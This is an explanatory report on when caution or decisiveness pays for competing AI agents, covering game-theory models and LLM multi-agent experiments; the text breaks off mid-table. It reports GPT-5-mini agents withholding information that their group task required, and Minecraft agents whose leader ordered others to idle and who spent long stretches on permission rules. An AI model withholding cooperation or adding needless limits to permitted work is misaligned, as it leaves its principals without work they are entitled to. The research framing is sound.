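# Caution and decisiveness in AI agents that compete with other agents

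## What caution and decisiveness mean in a game

An AI agent is a program that chooses its own actions to pursue a goal, now usually by means of a large language model. When several agents share a game, a market or a road, each one's result depends on what the others do, and each must repeatedly choose between acting at once and holding back. In a contest that only the last survivor wins, for example, one agent might propose a truce while another shoots. *A Robot is Sprinting Towards You* (Liang, 2026) reports similar behavior in thirty matches among eleven language models. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 asked for truces more than any other model, while xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast attacked and won most often.

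It is tempting to call the first agent cautious and the second decisive, and then count wins. But "caution" covers at least four behaviours:

- waiting for information, which means putting off a move until the agent knows more;
- avoiding risk, which means giving up some possible gain to escape a bad outcome;
- not striking first, which means declining to harm a rival that has not attacked;
- seeking agreement, which means asking, offering or bargaining before acting.

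An agent can show one of these without the others. A patient sniper may wait for hours and still be as aggressive as anyone on the field. Grok was a little like this. Its notes to itself included a rule to fire only when the hit chance was above 90%, or 85% in another version that Liang shows. A border guard with orders never to fire first may still stand within range of the other side's guns. A negotiator may also take large risks to get a deal. Sonnet, for example, revealed its position to rivals more often than any other model did, which was dangerous.

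There is some evidence that these kinds of caution also vary separately across language models. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) had 25 models play 38 standard games. Cooperation ranged from 1.5% (GPT-5 Nano) to 71.5% (Claude Opus 4.6), while appetite for risk barely varied, with 20 of the 25 models scoring below 0.09 on an index of risk-taking. The data seem to give less support to Affonso's claim that cooperative models bargain just as hard as the rest, since Anthropic's models, the most cooperative group, demanded 32 to 41% of the pot and OpenAI's newest models demanded more. The frontier models also played each pairing only once, so their individual scores are rough. Even so, a single "caution score" for these models would average traits that don't vary together.

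### Decisiveness, haste, aggression and skill

Decisiveness means committing early to a course of action and carrying it out. It need not harm anyone. For example, a driver on a narrow lane can be decisive in yielding, by pulling into a passing place as soon as a truck appears and staying there. A hasty agent acts before using information it could easily have obtained, whereas a decisive agent may have worked out its plan long before acting. Aggression means gaining by harming a rival, and it can be slow, as when a sniper waits for a shot.

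So an agent can be both cautious and decisive. The driver in the passing place, for example, avoids risk by committing early. Of the forms of caution, only waiting is directly opposed to early commitment, though seeking agreement usually conflicts with it in practice because talking takes time. Comparing "cautious" with "decisive" therefore requires naming the two courses of action being compared.

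Caution and decisiveness are harder to tell apart from skill than from haste or aggression. An agent that stalls because it has misread the rules is not being cautious. In one match, Grok spent about a hundred turns stuck against a wall, which would look like patience to someone who saw only a log of its moves.

Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, separated unwillingness to cooperate from lack of skill. Ten copies of a model each held pieces of information that the others needed for their tasks. The sender lost nothing by sharing a piece, and the instructions told every agent to maximise the group's revenue. The researchers automated one half of the exchange at a time. A shortfall when the system made all the requests pointed to agents withholding information, because they only had to answer. When the system gave all the answers, the agents only had to ask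 and submit finished work, so a shortfall pointed to poor execution.

Two of the models, both from 2025, performed similarly without automation: GPT-5-mini reached 38.6% of the best possible output and Gemini 2.5 Flash 30.5%. With answers automated, GPT-5-mini rose to 95.3% and Flash slipped to 25.6%. With requests automated, Flash rose to 86.4% and GPT-5-mini fell to 18.6%. GPT-5-mini could do the work but didn't share, while Flash shared but couldn't do the work. However, automatic requests should not make an agent less productive if it is merely unwilling to share, so GPT-5-mini may also have lacked the skill to cope with so many messages.

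### The value of caution

A policy is an agent's rule for choosing an action in each situation. Given one cautious policy and one decisive policy, the value of caution is the difference in what they earn:

V(E, O) = U(cautious; E, O) − U(decisive; E, O)

E is the environment, which consists of the rules, the payoffs, the number of rounds, and what each agent can see. O is the other agents' policies. U is the expected payoff, the sum of each possible payoff times its probability. When V is positive, caution is the better choice. This notation is this report's own way of tracking what a comparison holds fixed, not an established measure in game theory.

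How an agent should treat risk depends a good deal on what sort of game E is. In a zero-sum game, such as chess, one side's gain is exactly the others' loss. In a mixed-motive game, the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict. For example, two drivers at a junction both want to go first, but both also want to avoid a collision. One careful rule, called maximin, is to pick the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) points out that this rule makes more sense in a zero-sum game, where a rational opponent is trying to lower your score, than in a game where the other player may be happy to see you do well.

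A one-shot game is played once, while a repeated game is played many times by the same players, who can reward or punish each other's earlier moves. If everyone knows which round is the last, that round works like a one-shot game because nobody can retaliate afterward. In Affonso's ten-round games, Google's Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through round nine and never in round ten.

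An equilibrium is a set of policies, one per player, in which no player can gain by changing only its own. It need not be good for anyone, and agents do not always reach one. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) covers two games, one about sharing network resources and one in which firms choose how much to produce. Language-model agents told that the game would last many rounds and was not zero-sum tended to cooperate instead of settling into equilibrium. The prompt's description of the game is therefore also part of E.

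### Three small games

Much of the theory of caution runs on three tables. In each, the row player's payoff comes first.

The stag hunt goes back to a story of Rousseau's. Two hunters can take a stag together, or either can leave to catch a hare alone. Skyrms (2001), in *The Stag Hunt*, gives it these payoffs:

| | Other hunts stag | Other hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| Hunt stag | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| Hunt hare | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

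In the stag hunt, both hunters choosing stag is an equilibrium, and so is both choosing hare. Let q be the probability that the other hunter chooses stag. Hare yields 3 regardless and stag yields 4q on average, so if hunting hare is the cautious policy, its advantage is V = 3 − 4q. V is +1 at q = 0.5, zero at q = 0.75 and −0.6 at q = 0.9. Skyrms's "cautious player", who thinks the other hunter is equally likely to choose stag or hare, hunts hare.

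The stag hunt tests both whether an agent avoids risk and whether it seeks agreement, and these aims can lead to different choices. An agent that only avoids risk hunts the hare, but one that first asks its partner may get a believable answer that the partner will hunt the stag. That answer raises q, the probability that the partner hunts the stag, enough to make the stag the better choice.

In chicken, two drivers head straight for each other and each can swerve or keep going. These payoffs are illustrative:

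| | Other swerves | Other goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| Swerve | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| Go straight | 4, 2 | 0, 0 |

Chicken's order of preferences also appears in much less dangerous situations. The online text *Social Dilemmas* gives the example of parents who have to provide refreshments for a school party. Each would most like someone else to do it, then to share the job, then to do it all, and would least like there to be no party. Chicken tests whether a player avoids the risk that a rival won't give way. If s is the probability that the other driver swerves, swerving has the value V = 2 − 3s, which is +0.5 at s = 0.5 and −0.7 at s = 0.9. Changing the crash payoff from 0 to −100 changes only E, not the drivers, but going straight then beats swerving only if s is above 99%.

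The third game is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player can cooperate or defect. Defecting raises a player's own payoff at the other's expense. With Skyrms's numbers:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Defect | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

This game tests whether a player refrains from defecting first. In a single round, cooperating always yields 1 less than defecting: 3 instead of 4 if the other player cooperates, and 1 instead of 2 if the other player defects. Mutual defection is therefore the only equilibrium, though both players would prefer mutual cooperation.

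Restraint can be the better choice when the prisoner's dilemma is repeated. Skyrms supposes that each round has a 0.6 chance of being followed by another, which makes 2.5 rounds on average. He compares a player who always defects with one who cooperates until the other defects and then defects for good. Two players of the second type each get 3 a round, or 7.5 in total on average. A constant defector who meets one of them gets 4 in the first round and 2 in each later round, or 7 on average. Restraint therefore gains 0.5 against a partner who also shows it, but loses 1 against a constant defector (4 instead of 5). This makes the repeated dilemma a stag hunt, in which the better strategy depends on the other player's.

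None of the three tables tests waiting, because both players move simultaneously and would learn nothing by holding off. Testing it requires a game in which information arrives over time.

### One game, several answers

*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that varies E and O separately, which makes the dependence on them easy to see. Six players start with 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, every player puts 0, 2 or 4 units into a common fund. If the fund ends up below its target of 120 units, a catastrophe wipes out everyone's remaining money with probability p. An equal share of the target is 20 units per player.

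Take the cautious policy to be paying the equal share, as insurance, and the decisive one to be keeping everything from the start and accepting the gamble. The rules of the game then give these values of V, in units of money, for a player whose five partners follow a fixed script:

| Each partner pays | p = 0.1 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 every round | −16 | 0 | +16 |
| Nothing | −18 | −10 | −2 |
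| 4 every round | −20 | −20 | −20 |

If partners pay their share, the player's own 20 units complete the target, and paying is worthwhile once the catastrophe is more likely than not. If partners pay nothing, the target is out of reach, so the player's payment gives no protection. If partners overpay, the group is already safe. The same cautious choice to pay gains 16 units in one cell of the table and loses 20 in another.

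The language models hardly reacted to any of this. Playing against copies of themselves, four of the five paid roughly the equal share at every positive level of risk, and four of the five also paid when p was zero and the money could protect nothing. No model switched to paying nothing when its partners' play made every payment a loss. Some of this may come from the wording, since the basic prompt included the instruction that the group "must" reach the target but left out the player's own goal. Most models paid less at zero risk under a prompt in which only the agent's own cash mattered. But several models correctly picked the option with the higher expected payoff when asked separately, and still contributed much as before.

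### Why two models make a poor comparison

Liang's result, with Grok far ahead of Sonnet, does not measure V, because the two models differ in how they read a map, how well they aim and what they write down between matches, as well as in their willingness to shoot first. *AI Agent Behavioral Science* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) argues more generally that an agent's behaviour comes from the whole system around the model, including its memory and tools, and from its interactions with other agents. O also varied between the models, because each match had one copy of every model, so Sonnet always faced Grok while Grok never faced itself.

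A cleaner comparison keeps the same model and changes only its policy. O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperate to Compete*, built a conquest game in which players negotiate in private while racing to complete secret objectives. Changing only the prompt to alter how the agents negotiated raised their win rate from 22.2% to 32.7%, a gain that differences in underlying ability cannot explain. The gain is still not quite V, because the new prompts aimed at better bargaining in general and may have changed several habits at once.

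Matches between copies of one model have a different problem. Giving every copy a new prompt changes the opponents along with the player, so O changes whenever the policy does. Scripted partners, like those of Huynh and colleagues, avoid this, but they are simpler than any opponent an agent would meet outside the laboratory.

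## Waiting for information, alone and among rivals

Waiting is worthwhile only if information that could change the decision will arrive in the meantime. Its value also depends on who else can act first. A small example, an investment project, illustrates most of the theory.

### One investor

An investor can build a project that costs 100 and is equally likely to be worth 180 or 40. Its average value is 110, so building today earns 10 on average. One period from now, the investor will learn the true value. If it is 180, building earns 80, and if it is 40, the investor doesn't build and loses nothing. Money received one period later is worth 0.9 times as much as money today, so waiting is worth 0.9 × 0.5 × 80 = 36.

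That 36 is the option value, the value of keeping the choice open until more is known. The value of caution is V = 36 − 10 = +26, and all of it comes from being able to decide not to build. If the two possible values were 115 and 105, the average would still be 110, but the investor would build in either case, and waiting would only reduce the gain from 10 to 9.

McDonald and Siegel (1982) pointed out in *The Value of Waiting to Invest* that the everyday rule "invest if benefits exceed costs" ignores what an investor can gain by waiting. The published version (McDonald and Siegel, 1986) derives the best rule for an irreversible project whose benefits and costs both drift randomly. In its simulations, with reasonable parameter values, it was best to wait until the benefits were twice the costs. The small example happens to give a similar ratio. With the same two possible values, the investor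 should build at once only if the cost is below about 53, where the average benefit is 2.1 times the cost.

The economists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck, who wrote the standard textbook on the subject, count the lost option as part of the cost of building. Building today therefore costs 136, made up of 100 in money and an option worth 36, and returns something worth 110.

### A rival for the same project

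The simplest way to add rivals is to assume that the firm's own choices don't affect when they enter. *Strategic investment under uncertainty* treats expected entry as a higher running cost of waiting, and random entry as a risk that profits suddenly drop. Both are reasons to invest earlier. In the example, if the project vanishes during the wait with probability h, waiting is worth 36(1 − h), which is more than the 10 from investing now as long as h is below 72%.

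But this doesn't explain why the rival enters when it does. A real rival faces the same choice as the investor, and its decision depends on what it expects the investor to do. Suppose two investors want the same project, both will learn its value next period, and a fair draw decides who builds if both try at once. If both wait, each expects half of 36.

| | Rival waits | Rival acts |
|---|---|---|
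| Wait | 18, 18 | 0, 10 |
| Act | 10, 0 | 5, 5 |

This is a stag hunt in which waiting corresponds to hunting the stag. Both investors waiting is an equilibrium, because an investor who acts while the other waits gets 10 instead of 18. Both acting is also an equilibrium, because an investor who waits alone gets nothing instead of 5.

Let a be the probability that the rival acts now. Waiting is worth 18(1 − a) and acting is worth 10(1 − a) + 5a, so V = 8 − 13a. Waiting is better only when a is below 8/13, or about 62%. V is +8 if the rival is sure to wait, +1.5 if the rival has a 50% chance of acting, and −5 if the rival is sure to act. Even a rival who is sure to wait reduces V from 26 to 8, because the investor must share the gains from waiting but would have the early project to itself.

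Economists call the early move preemption. Fudenberg and Tirole (1985), in *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology*, studied it for firms deciding when to adopt a new technology. If leading is worth more than following, each of two firms gains by adopting just before the other, so adoption happens earlier and earlier until leading is worth no more than following. However, if the gain from preemption is small enough, there is also an equilibrium in which both firms adopt late, which is the best outcome the two can share. The project game fits this second case, because jumping ahead earns less than waiting together.

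That changes with more investors, because each of n investors expects 36/n if all of them wait, while one who jumps ahead alone still earns 10. The last column below shows how large the average benefit must be, relative to the cost, before jumping ahead beats waiting together, with the possible values fixed at 180 and 40 and only the cost varying.

| Investors | Each one's value if all wait | Value of acting alone | Benefit ÷ cost at which jumping ahead starts to pay |
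|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36 | 10 | 2.09 |
| 2 | 18 | 10 | 1.23 |
| 3 | 12 | 10 | 1.13 |
| 4 | 9 | 10 | 1.09 |
| 10 | 3.6 | 10 | 1.03 |

With three investors, waiting together is still an equilibrium, but a fragile one. If the rivals act independently, waiting is the better choice only while each rival's chance of acting is below about 16%. With four investors, waiting together is no longer an equilibrium, and the game changes from a stag hunt to a prisoner's dilemma. An investor who expects the other three to wait gets 10 by acting and 9 by waiting, and one who expects anybody to act gets nothing by waiting. So all four act and earn 2.5 each, when they could have earned 9 each by waiting. A believable promise to wait would be enough for two investors, but four would need some way to punish anyone who broke it.

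The last column shows on a small scale what Steven Grenadier found in models of competing firms. A firm with no rivals waits to invest until it expects a large profit, but competition reduces the option value of waiting so much that firms invest almost as soon as they expect to break even.

This erosion isn't inevitable. *Preemption and Rent Dissipation with Multiple Investments* analyses two firms that add capacity in a growing market. If demand is volatile enough, or if the market's average growth rate is close to the risk-free interest rate, the only equilibrium is for both to invest together at the date best for society. Greater uncertainty also favours waiting in the project example. If the possible values are 220 and 0, the average is still 110 and acting alone still earns 10, but waiting is worth 54 to a lone investor and 13.5 to each of four. Waiting together is then an equilibrium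 for four again, although in this simple version everyone acting at once remains one too. More uncertainty therefore makes patience more valuable even among rivals, provided the uncertainty will be resolved soon.

### Letting someone else go first

So far, the news has arrived without anyone having to act, and only one investor could have the project. In the next example, two investors can each open the same kind of shop, in separate towns. Either both shops will be worth 180 or both will be worth 40, and neither investor will learn which until one of them builds.

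An investor who builds today earns 10. The other investor watches and builds only if the first succeeds, a strategy worth 36. If both wait, they learn nothing and face the same choice a period later, when building without that information is worth 9 in today's money.

| | Other waits | Other builds |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 9, 9 | 36, 10 |
| Build | 10, 36 | 10, 10 |

Here the second mover has the advantage, and V = 27a − 1, where a is again the other agent's chance of acting now. Waiting is better than acting now when that chance is above 1 in 27, or about 4%. A rival's readiness to act is therefore a reason to wait, whereas in the project race it was a reason to hurry.

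The game is a version of chicken in which building first corresponds to swerving. If the investors can't settle who goes first, and both use the same rule every period, then in equilibrium each builds with probability 1/27 per period. The first shop opens, on average, in about the fourteenth period. Each investor can expect to make 10, for a total of 20, whereas together they would have made 46 if one had built at the start.

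Economists study this problem as strategic experimentation, usually with "bandits", slot machines whose payout a player can learn only by pulling the arm. When everyone can see the results, players typically experiment less than would be best for the group, since each counts only its own benefit from a trial. But players also have a reason to experiment more, because a trial today may encourage others to experiment later, which helps the player who went first. In the model of *Strategic Experimentation with Private Payoffs* (2025), players see which arm the others pull but not what it pays, and in equilibrium they always experiment more than they would if the results were public.

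Researchers have begun to put language models in this position. In one game in *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (2026), an agent can take a safe 10 each round or pay 8 to try an unknown option. If the option pays 24, the agent nets 16. Other agents that can see the trial also learn from it.

The agents in *From Solo to Social Learning* (2026) tended to rely on one another. Those that could see peers pulling good arms crowded onto the same arms and stopped trying the rest. When the supply of arms was practically unlimited, watching others led agents to find fewer arms for themselves, in all three models. It is hard to tell whether they were free-riding or simply imitating. Agents also sometimes failed to act because they reasoned for so long about whether to watch, and whom, that they ran out of budget before pulling anything. Agents running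 the Qwen model completed a pull in 81.0% of rounds when they had peers to watch and in 98.1% when alone.

### When knowing more does harm

Free information can't hurt a lone investor, who can always ignore it, but it can hurt a player whose opponent knows the player has it, because the opponent will act differently.

Suppose an inventor owns a design that is equally likely to be worth 130 or 30 to her. A buyer could make better use of it, so it is worth 180 or 40 to him, respectively. While neither knows whether the value is high or low, the design is worth 80 to her on average and 110 to him, and they can split the difference at a price of 95.

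She might instead test the design in private before they trade. If the buyer doesn't know about the test, he still offers 95, and she sells him the design only if it is bad. If he does know, he realises that an offer of 95 will bring him only bad designs. To get a good one he would have to offer at least 130, but she would sell a bad one at that price too, so the design would be worth only 110 to him on average. They therefore trade only if the design is bad, at a price of about 35.

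| | Inventor's average result | Buyer's average gain |
|---|---|---|
| No test | 95 | 15 |
| Test, buyer unaware | 112.5 | −27.5 |
| Test, buyer aware | 82.5 | 2.5 |

The test is worth 17.5 to her if it stays secret, but it costs her 12.5 if he finds out about it, because he then knows she has the result but can't see it himself. If she could prove the result to him, they would trade at 155 or 35, and her average would return to 95.

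Private news can also prevent waiting in the project race. Suppose only one of the two investors will learn the project's value next period, and the other knows this. If the uninformed investor waits and then tries to build, it will share a good project but bear a bad one alone, for an expected payoff of 0.9 × (0.5 × 40 − 0.5 × 60) = −9. It therefore does better to build today, whatever the informed investor does. The informed investor's best reply is to build today too, for an expected payoff of 5. If both were going to learn the value, they could wait and expect 18 each, so the informed investor would gain by promising to share the news.

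Language models seem to have difficulty inferring what other people know from what they do, at least when the models stand in for human subjects. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) used them to rerun a queueing experiment by Kremer and Debo. Four customers decide in turn whether to buy a product, and some of them know how good it is. When the queue is short, the presence of informed customers can make the others less willing to buy, because informed customers would have queued for a good product. This was the only experiment in the sample for which no model reproduced the full set of results.

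### People who search against a rival

*Rivals in the dark* (Phillips, Hertwig and colleagues, 2014) tested 180 students in Basel to measure how much less people search when someone else may choose first. The full article is part of Phillips's 2014 thesis, *Adaptive Information Search and Judgment Strategies in Solitary and Competitive Tasks*.

Each student made five choices between two urns on a screen. Each urn held 100 numbered balls, some positive and some negative, and paid a tenth of their average value. Students could draw balls one at a time, for free, to find out which urn was better. Thirty-six of them played alone and drew for as long as they liked. The other 144 played in pairs. Both players in a pair drew at the same pace, and each could see which urn the other drew from but not the number on the ball. The first to stop chose an urn, and the other player got the remaining one.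 If both stopped at the same time and wanted the same urn, it was assigned at random.

Students playing alone drew a median of 18 times, while the median game between paired students ended after a single draw. Part of this drop is automatic, because the faster player ends the search for both. To account for this, Phillips and colleagues formed hypothetical pairs from the solitary players and took the shorter search from each pair. That gave a median of 11, so most of the drop came from players searching differently.

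Players on their own got the better urn 71% of the time. In pairs, the player who chose first got it 58% of the time, and the player who took the leftover urn got it 42% of the time. Haste made the choices in pairs worse, but choosing first still gave a player better odds than taking the leftover.

The simulations show why. Against a rival who will draw exactly eight times, the best plan is to stop after seven draws, which secures the better urn 83% of the time. Stopping after five lowers that only to 80%, but going on to nine lowers it to 16%. Because stopping slightly late is so much worse than stopping slightly early, a player who doesn't know the rival's plan should stop well before the rival's average. If the rival is equally likely to stop anywhere from 1 to 50 draws, the best number is 6. It is 18 against slow rivals and 1 against fast ones. The best number of draws also rose with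 the number of urns on offer and fell with the number of players, which is consistent with the project race.

One draw was about right against opponents as fast as the students turned out to be. The students could not have known this in advance, and they didn't seem to learn it. Losing the choice in one task did not make them clearly quicker in the next, perhaps because nobody told them what they had earned until the end.

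In the urn game, one player always gets the better urn and the other the worse one, so the pair does equally well however long it searches, and haste only changes who gets which urn. In the project race, haste destroys value because the investors build projects they would have turned down a period later.

A single draw is also unlikely to reveal a rare danger. If one ball in twenty carries a ruinous loss, an agent that draws once has a 5% chance of seeing it, while an agent that draws nine times, half the solitary median, has a 37% chance. *Decisions from experience* (Frey, 2020) compared searching alone with searching under competition in "kind" environments and in "wicked" ones, which contain such rare events. Rushing because of competition harmed choices most in the wicked environments.

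There are two reasons not to generalize the Basel result. First, people may already search too much when they are alone. McCaughey, Ziegler and Fiedler (2024) note that earlier experiments in which deciding slowly was a disadvantage found marked oversampling, which various interventions failed to correct, so some of the searching people give up when they face a rival may have been unnecessary. Second, a rival doesn't always make people hurry. In the rapid-choice tasks of *Using cognitive modeling to examine the effects of competition*, people with an opponent answered less cautiously when they had to outscore the opponent before a fixed deadline, but more cautiously when they had to reach a target score first. This may be because people feel more time pressure from a known deadline than from an opponent's unknown finishing time.

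### AI agents that stop to look

Krusniak, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Competitive Information Gathering for Partially Observable Trajectory Games*, tested something close to V for information-gathering by competing AI agents. Their agents were simulated robots with planning software, not language models. In a game of tag, a pursuing drone tried to stay close to an evading one, and each could see clearly only in the direction it was flying. An "active" planner considered what it might see later and how it would respond, so it sometimes turned briefly to check where the other drone was. A "passive" planner used only what it had already seen. The researchers ran every combination of planners twenty times, so an agent's two policies can be compared against the same type of opponent.

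| Average distance between the drones | Passive pursuer | Active pursuer |
|---|---|---|
| Passive evader | 12.58 | 9.97 |
| Active evader | 13.97 | 12.98 |

Looking helped both sides. The pursuer closed the gap by 2.6 units against a passive evader but by only 1.0 against an active one. The evader gained 1.4 against a passive pursuer and 3.0 against an active one. The standard errors are between 1.2 and 1.9, so the individual differences are imprecise, though Krusniak and colleagues report that several in this game were statistically significant.

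When they added obstacles to hide behind, active planning made the evader's results slightly worse, by 0.7 and 1.2 units. They suspect that hiding well takes a longer memory than the planner's six steps, so reasoning about information only complicated the search for a plan. Looking also took only a moment away from fleeing in these games, and no rival could end the game during that moment, as a student in Basel could.

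Language models have been tested less directly. *GRACE* (2025) set up live quiz matches, including 55 between a model and a team of people. A moderator read out progressively easier clues, and either side could interrupt to answer. Much as in the urn game, waiting made an answer more likely to be correct but risked losing the question to the other side. However, the researchers computed in advance when the model would be confident enough to buzz, so it could not buzz earlier against a fast team.

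In other experiments, without a rival, language models often gather information badly. *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?* (Grand and Pepe, 2025) tested models on a cooperative form of Battleship, in which a captain can fire at a hidden fleet or first ask a partner about it. Many of the models were worse than the 42 human players at asking informative questions and picking good shots. A yes-or-no answer can give at most one bit of information, and better methods for choosing questions raised the expected information from each question by up to 0.227 bits.

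Models can also commit too early without any pressure. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), an agent delegated a task in each of 50 rounds to one of two peers, one of which was better. Over 30 runs, the models mostly settled on one peer within the first few rounds and stayed with it, often the worse one. A standard algorithm that keeps testing the option it knows less about found the better peer and mostly stuck to it. A language model that decides quickly against a rival may therefore not be responding to the rival. Testing this would require running the same model on the same task with and without a rival, as Phillips and colleagues did with their students.

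## Avoiding risk when failure is cheap and when it is final

An agent that has learned all it can may still face a gamble. Whether it should take the gamble depends largely on how bad a failure would be and how long the agent expects to keep operating. Both factors matter even when the agent has no rivals.

### The price of a failure

Suppose an agent takes a series of steps, each either careful or bold. A careful step always earns 1 point. A bold step earns 3 points if it succeeds, but it has a 5% chance of failing and earning nothing.

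If the agent loses 10 points for each failure and then continues, a bold step earns 0.95 × 3 − 0.05 × 10 = 2.35 points on average. The value of caution is V = 1 − 2.35 = −1.35 points per step, regardless of how long the run is.

Now suppose that a failure ends the run, though the agent keeps the points it already has. To collect the points for step k, a bold agent must succeed k times in a row, which has probability 0.95^k. Over N steps it can expect

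3 × (0.95 + 0.95² + … + 0.95^N) = 57 × (1 − 0.95^N).

A bold agent's expected earnings never exceed 57, because it averages only 19 successful steps before it fails. A careful agent earns N in a run of N steps, so it earns more on average in any run longer than 53 steps.

| Steps in the run | Always bold | Always careful | V | Careful, then bold for the last 21 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 22.9 | 10 | −12.9 | 22.9 |
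| 21 | 37.6 | 21 | −16.6 | 37.6 |
| 53 | 53.2 | 53 | −0.2 | 69.6 |
| 100 | 56.7 | 100 | +43.3 | 116.6 |

The plan in the last column is the best available. Leaving aside losses from failure, a bold step earns 2.85 points on average, 1.85 more than a careful one. That gain justifies a 5% risk only if failure loses the agent less than 1.85 ÷ 0.05 = 37 points. A failure that ends the run loses the agent whatever it would have earned in the remaining steps. The agent should therefore be careful until 21 steps remain, when the rest of the run becomes worth less than 37 points, and bold from then on.

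Agents often don't know when a run will end. If every step has the same chance of being the last, for reasons outside the agent's control, the agent never reaches a final stretch in which to be bold. Caution is then better if that chance is below 1 in 38, meaning the run is expected to last more than 38 steps, and boldness is better if it is higher. Dangerous rivals can raise this chance, so they can be a reason to take more risks, unless caution also protects the agent from them.

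All these figures are averages. In a run of 53 steps, the bold and careful policies earn almost the same, but 93% of bold runs fail before the end. An agent that values survival for its own sake should therefore choose caution in shorter runs too.

A failure can also erase an agent's progress but let it try again. Suppose a task takes 100 successful steps and a bold agent fails 5% of the steps it tries. If it only has to repeat the failed step, it needs about 105 steps on average. If every failure makes it start over, it needs about 3,360. A careful agent that never fails but takes three times as long over each step would finish in the time of 300 bold steps, which is nearly three times as long as the bold agent takes in the first case and about one-eleventh as long in the second.

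The video game Minecraft, in which players gather materials, build and fight off monsters, has a "Hardcore" mode where death ends the game. TMZ's *Kai Cenat, IShowSpeed Finally Beat Minecraft Hardcore After 105 Hours* (2024) describes two streamers who died 42 times, starting a new game each time, before they killed the final boss, the Ender Dragon. In the ordinary mode, players who die drop their belongings and return immediately. Two groups of AI agents played under the ordinary rule in 2026, with very different results.

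### Fifty agents indoors

Y Combinator Labs' *Agents in Games* (2026) describes Civ50, a joint run with Olam Labs, which builds environments for testing groups of agents. Fifty copies of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol shared a Minecraft world for three hours with one goal: "Build a thriving civilization." They could message each other and keep files on a shared machine.

The agents began by cutting down almost every tree within reach in 90 seconds. When night fell, monsters caught many of them in the open. A zombie chased down one agent that had been mining coal, and a spider killed another that was carrying fertilizer to the farm.

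Y Combinator Labs counted 34 deaths in three hours, 22 of them before the twentieth minute. Ámbito's *Resultado inesperado* correctly reported 22 deaths that night and 34 for the whole run, while Xataka reported 34 that night.

These deaths had minor consequences. An agent that died lost its gear and came back, and the death was logged. Even so, the agents abandoned many of their more ambitious projects and spent the following nights in shelters. There were only 12 more deaths in the remaining 160 minutes. After the third night, an agent named Ada, which had become the leader because its name came first in the directory, told the others to stop optional digging, building and distant scouting, and to "Idle in lit closed shelters until assigned short productive tasks."

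The colony also went hungry. Ámbito attributes this to the sheltering, since agents indoors were not gathering food. But Ada's memo gives a "hungry workforce" as the reason for the order, so hunger probably also led to sheltering. Resting saves food in Minecraft but doesn't produce any. Berliner Zeitung's *50 KIs sollten eine Zivilisation gründen* describes an agent called Bram that asked eleven others for string to make a fishing rod and finally killed a spider to get some. By the time the rod was ready, Bram was too hungry to walk to the water and gave the rod away.

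Under Minecraft's standard rules, players who die also come back with a full food bar, so dying would have left a starving agent that carried nothing of value better off.

The agents also spent a lot of time deciding who was allowed to do what. Four of them took 11 minutes to appoint a "sole fertilizer operator" for one piece of bone meal on one block of wheat, according to the researchers' account in Tom's Hardware's *AI agent swarms unleashed in Minecraft to ‘build a thriving civilization’*. They were seeking agreement rather than avoiding danger, but they still spent a combined 44 minutes on a discussion that could at most have prevented the waste of one piece of bone meal.

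Similarly, after Ada threw a cooked chicken to a hungry agent and another agent picked it up and ate it, the colony switched from throwing food to using labelled chests. Berliner Zeitung reports that the word for throwing appeared in 7 messages before the incident and 125 afterwards, 85 of which were warnings.

It is hard to say how much of the colony's trouble came from caution, because there was only one run, with one model and no bolder colony to compare it with. Fifty agents starting in the same place also need a lot of food, however cautious they are. And GPT-6.1 Sol doesn't seem to be cautious in general, since it played more aggressively than Claude Opus 5.5 in the team matches that the same researchers staged.

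The researchers said the behaviour "felt similar to patterns seen while working with coding agents", according to Tom's Hardware. The model may have brought habits from software work, where a careless command can do permanent damage, into a game where almost nothing is lost permanently. This is a guess, and the next group of agents is some evidence against it.

### 605 deaths and a dragon

Faldor, Singh and Raileanu (2026), in *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*, put four agents running on Google's Gemini 4 Argon in a newly generated world and told them to defeat the Ender Dragon. The agents succeeded after 27 hours and 14 minutes and 605 deaths. Each agent died about once every 11 minutes, whereas an agent in Civ50 died about once every four and a half hours.

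Infobae's *Gemini de Google logra terminar Minecraft después de 27 horas* (2026) attributes 351 of the deaths to ordinary monsters, 69 to the dragon, 67 to drowning, 57 to falls into the void and 47 to lava.

Some of the falls were deliberate, because dying set these agents back so little that they could use it to travel. A player who dies wakes up in its bed in the main world, so jumping into the void is a quick way home from the End, the separate realm where the dragon lives. When the dragon got stuck seventeen and a half hours in, all four agents jumped within six minutes, because the game resets the dragon once the End is empty.

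The agents were more careful with things that were hard to replace. To collect ender pearls from Endermen, which are tall and dangerous creatures, they built shelters too low for an Enderman to enter. When one agent drowned while carrying all twelve of the Eyes of Ender that open the way to the dragon, two agents told a teammate exactly where the items were and when they would vanish. The teammate recovered all twelve with two and a half minutes to spare. Earlier, an agent had burned to death with twelve pieces of blaze powder, an ingredient of the Eyes, and the team had needed more than six hours to bring any home.

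How damaging a death was depended on what the agent was carrying, and the team seems to have been somewhat more careful when it had more to lose. However, Faldor and colleagues didn't measure this, and the incidents they describe may not be typical.

Because dying had little consequence, the team could also persist for hours with attacks that had little chance of working. The agents opened the portal to the End after about 13 hours. They studied the dragon between attempts, even reading its internal state from the game, and wrote rules for fighting it. But it was about 21 hours before one of them pointed out that ten crystals on tall pillars kept restoring the dragon's health. Destroying the crystals and killing the dragon took about six more hours. The agents might have finished much sooner if they had first looked for the cause of the dragon's recovery.

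The two runs differed in much more than attitude to risk, so they don't show that bold agents succeed in Minecraft and cautious ones starve.

| | Civ50 | Dragon run |
|---|---|---|
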